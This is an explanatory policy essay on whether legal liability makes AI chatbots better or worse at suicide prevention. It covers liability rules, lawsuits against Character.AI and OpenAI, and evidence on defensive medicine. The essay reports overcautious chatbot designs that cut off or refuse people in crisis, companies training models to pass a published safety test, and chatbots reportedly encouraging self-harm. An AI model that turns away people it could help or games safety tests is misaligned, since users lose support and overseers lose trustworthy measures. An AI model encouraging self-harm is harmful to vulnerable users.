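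Miers and Yeh start from the fact that no chatbot can prevent every suicide. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever someone dies after a conversation, its safest course is to show a hotline number at any hint of distress or to end the conversation. Miers and Yeh expect this to shame or frustrate some people and discourage them from confiding again. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, because a system that sometimes fails could lead to a claim. Users would then take these conversations to places with less oversight, as the article says they did when social media companies restricted talk of suicide. Miers and Yeh want legislators to consider a liability shield like Section 230 and to fund better detection.

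Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, from a technology policy blog, uses the history of Section 230 to argue against more liability for chatbots. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. A service that moderated nothing was therefore safer from lawsuits. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating, and Techdirt wants the same protection for chatbots that try to help people in distress.

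Both articles overstate the legal risk. Miers and Yeh write that liability "attaches to any conversation later linked to harm", but families suing over a death have to prove that a defect or carelessness caused it. California's SB 243 requires a crisis protocol and doesn't require companies to end the conversation after a referral. But a company pays its lawyers even when it wins, and there is stronger evidence against it when a conversation went badly than when none took place. The lawsuits may also push companies to cut people off, since the Raine family's complaints about ChatGPT include that it never ended a conversation.

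### An invented choice between two responses

Suppose 100,000 people in crisis write to a chatbot. If it only gives them a hotline number, 20 of them die by suicide. If it stays in a supportive conversation, 15 die. The company pays $5 million for each death it is liable for.

| What the company pays for | Cost of giving only a hotline number | Cost of a supportive conversation | Cheaper response |
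|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that follow a conversation | $0 | $75 million | Hotline number |
| Deaths that follow either response | $100 million | $75 million | Conversation |
| Deaths beyond those expected with the safest tested design | $25 million | $0 | Conversation |

If the company pays only for deaths that follow a conversation, it saves $75 million by choosing the response with five more deaths. Making it pay for deaths after either response removes that incentive, but it then also pays for 15 deaths that neither response would have prevented. It could avoid paying anything by closing the account of anyone who seemed to be at risk. If 22 people died because of those closures, the broader rule would have led to more deaths than the narrower one.

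Attaching liability to the tested design avoids that problem. The supportive conversation still has a $25 million advantage, but a company that offers it owes nothing, so it has no reason to turn people away.

This rule would be hard to apply in an ordinary lawsuit. Of the 20 people who died after receiving only a hotline number, 15 would have died anyway. The chance that the design caused any one death is therefore 25%, which is too low for a family to win on statistics alone. A court could instead award each of the 20 families a quarter of its damages, which would also cost the company $25 million. Some US states allow something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. A regulator could also fine the company for the design without linking the design to any particular death.

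The example assumes that a supportive conversation is safer, which nobody has established. If the two death rates were reversed, holding the company liable only for deaths that follow a conversation would lead it to choose the safer response. Which response is safer could also differ between products. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, most companion-app conversations with a user who had an explicit plan included at least one dangerous reply, so some of those apps might do better to give a hotline number and stop.

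### Four rules and their loopholes

Legislators and courts can choose among several liability rules, and each rewards different behaviour. The table shows strict liability in its purest form, but the strict liability claims against chatbot companies also require a defect.

| Rule | When the company pays | Behaviour it rewards | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | It caused harm by taking less care than a reasonable company would | Precautions that a court will recognise, with records of them | Write a protocol, appoint expert advisers and copy competitors, without checking whether users get help |
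| **Strict liability** | Its product caused harm, however careful it was | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but also avoiding risky users | Put the chatbot in a subsidiary with too few assets to pay claims |
| **Safe harbour** | It caused harm and did not meet an agreed standard | Meeting the standard, but not exceeding it | Train the model to pass the published test |
| **Penalty for concealment** | It hid a risk it knew about | Disclosing known risks | Avoid looking for risks, or bury them in a long document |

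Under a negligence rule, a company's own research and monitoring can be used as evidence against it, as the alleged flags in *Raine* might be. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to detect less, as Miers and Yeh fear. But ignorance is only a partial defence, since a court can also ask what a reasonable company would have discovered. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring every company to test for the same risks, so that none could gain an advantage by avoiding the tests.

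Strict liability gives a company the strongest reason to look for safer designs, but only while it can pay. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. At $5 million a death, 10 to 20 successful claims would use up those assets, and any further harm would cost the owners nothing. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged more for dangerous designs. State officials can also seek safety conditions when a bankrupt company sells its product. Forty attorneys general did this in Character.AI's case, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

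A safe harbour is the most direct answer to the backfire argument, because a company could keep talking to someone in crisis without risking its own survival if the conversation ended badly. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for crisis support and also want developers to cooperate with independent audits. That would be a narrower protection than Section 230, which covers a platform whether or not it tries to moderate.

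The protection would only be as good as the standard for earning it. ChatGPT for Teens would probably have qualified under OpenAI's own self-harm test, even though it missed referrals in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. An independent body could keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly. It could also limit the protection to the crisis response, so that a company with a good score could still be held liable for a design that encouraged dependence.

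Penalties for concealment can work without proof of what caused a death. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general allege the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious safety risks. Penalties for concealment could also strengthen a safe harbour if companies that hid bad test results lost its protection. But they would leave a company free to run a dangerous product if it openly described the danger.

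### What companies changed after families sued

On the day Sewell Setzer's family sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources. A year later, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, 2025, limit minors to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new age-checking system, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

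Futurism's *Scratch That* notes that the company's announcement of the ban never mentioned the lawsuits and instead cited news reports and questions from regulators. Some of those questions were about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A company has legal reasons not to credit a lawsuit, so the omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits played no part, but regulators and bad publicity could have been enough to prompt the ban without them.

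The ban partly fits the prediction by Miers and Yeh, because the company withdrew the product from a group of users instead of making it safe for them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected that age restrictions also removed comfort and creative play. An expert quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* warned parents that teenagers could be vulnerable when they abruptly lose a chatbot. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not addressed this danger. She said it also had not changed the features that make people dependent, which affect adults too.

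Character.AI does not seem to have become too cautious with adults. Its characters did worst in the 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues. A lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025, after the first family had sued, chatbots on the platform encouraged users to harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour in a more recent trial. Being sued may have led the company to remove children from its chats before it improved the chats themselves.

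OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies will invest less in detection. The Raine family sued in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In October it estimated that a model update had reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It later added safety summaries, alerts to trusted contacts and tests that simulate long conversations. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so this extra detection apparently did not make ordinary conversations worse.

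Some of this work was probably under way before the lawsuit, and OpenAI also faced pressure from regulators and the press. The companies may have responded differently because OpenAI could afford clinicians, new models and human reviewers, while Character.AI had only about 70 employees in 2025. If so, liability could improve the largest chatbots while driving smaller companies out of emotional support, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

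Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits destroy otherwise healthy companies. The company said in its filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

### What happened when doctors feared lawsuits

Economists have spent decades studying a similar problem in medicine called defensive medicine, in which doctors make decisions mainly to avoid being sued. They may order an unnecessary scan, much as a chatbot might show an unnecessary hotline number, or they may avoid risky patients altogether.

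In a 2005 survey led by David Studdert, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. More worryingly for chatbots, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems. The doctors reported their own behaviour during a crisis over insurance costs, so they may have exaggerated.

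Studies of actual treatment find smaller effects. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that laws directly limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without substantially increasing deaths or complications. In 2019 Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military health system who could sue with those who could not, and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. These results suggest that liability makes doctors waste money, but they don't show that it harms patients. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages, which suggests that liability makes care safer.

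State laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims of dangerous patients may be a closer comparison. Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that these laws had increased homicides by about 5%. Therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous, or patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists. This is only one study, and its state-level data don't show what happened in therapy. The finding is more relevant to mandatory alerts than to liability for bad replies.

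Chatbot companies could react more strongly to liability than doctors do. An unnecessary scan costs money and takes up staff time, but an automatic hotline message costs almost nothing, and one company decision applies to every user. But a company can measure the effects of that decision across millions of conversations, which no individual doctor can do.

### Who pays without liability

Without liability, the cost of harm falls on users and their families, who know the least about how the product works. If a chatbot's design contributes to someone's breakdown, the user loses wages and pays for treatment, or a family loses a parent's income, while the company keeps whatever it saved by not fixing the design.

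A full shield would not make companies choose the better response either. In the invented example, it would reduce the legal cost of both responses to zero, removing a reason to cut people off. But if the supportive conversation cost even slightly more to build and run, a company concerned only with profit would still give people a hotline number.

Techdirt replies that a shield for supportive conversations could coexist with other rules, such as a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. That would preserve some accountability for design, but bereaved families would still receive no compensation if a protected conversation contributed to a death. A compensation fund could handle payments to families separately from accountability for design. The United States has paid for certain vaccine injuries this way since the late 1980s, using a tax on each dose. Deciding whom to pay would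 be harder with a chatbot fund, because people become suicidal for many reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

The disagreement depends partly on whether people in crisis do better after a supportive conversation than after a referral alone. By the formula used earlier for rare outcomes, a trial would need about 1.1 million people in crisis in each group to detect a difference between 20 and 15 deaths per 100,000. OpenAI could find that many people within weeks, but it would also have to learn who had died. A much smaller trial could measure whether people contacted a friend or a helpline, and whether they were still distressed the next day.

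The harm a cautious chatbot does also depends on where people go after it turns them away. It does little damage if most call a friend or a crisis line, but Miers and Yeh have a much stronger case if people move to a less careful chatbot or tell nobody. Researchers could follow up with people whose conversations ended in a refusal, including those who then stopped using the product.

Nobody yet knows how companies will respond to the new laws. Starting January 1, 2027, injured people can sue under Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws. Researchers could send chatbots the same simulated crisis conversations from those states and from states without such laws, before and after that date, and count refusals, referrals and harmful replies. A rise in refusals only where the laws apply would support the backfire argument, while fewer harmful replies with no rise in refusals would count against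 it. If companies changed their products nationwide, this comparison would miss the effect, and researchers would need the companies' records of what they changed and why.
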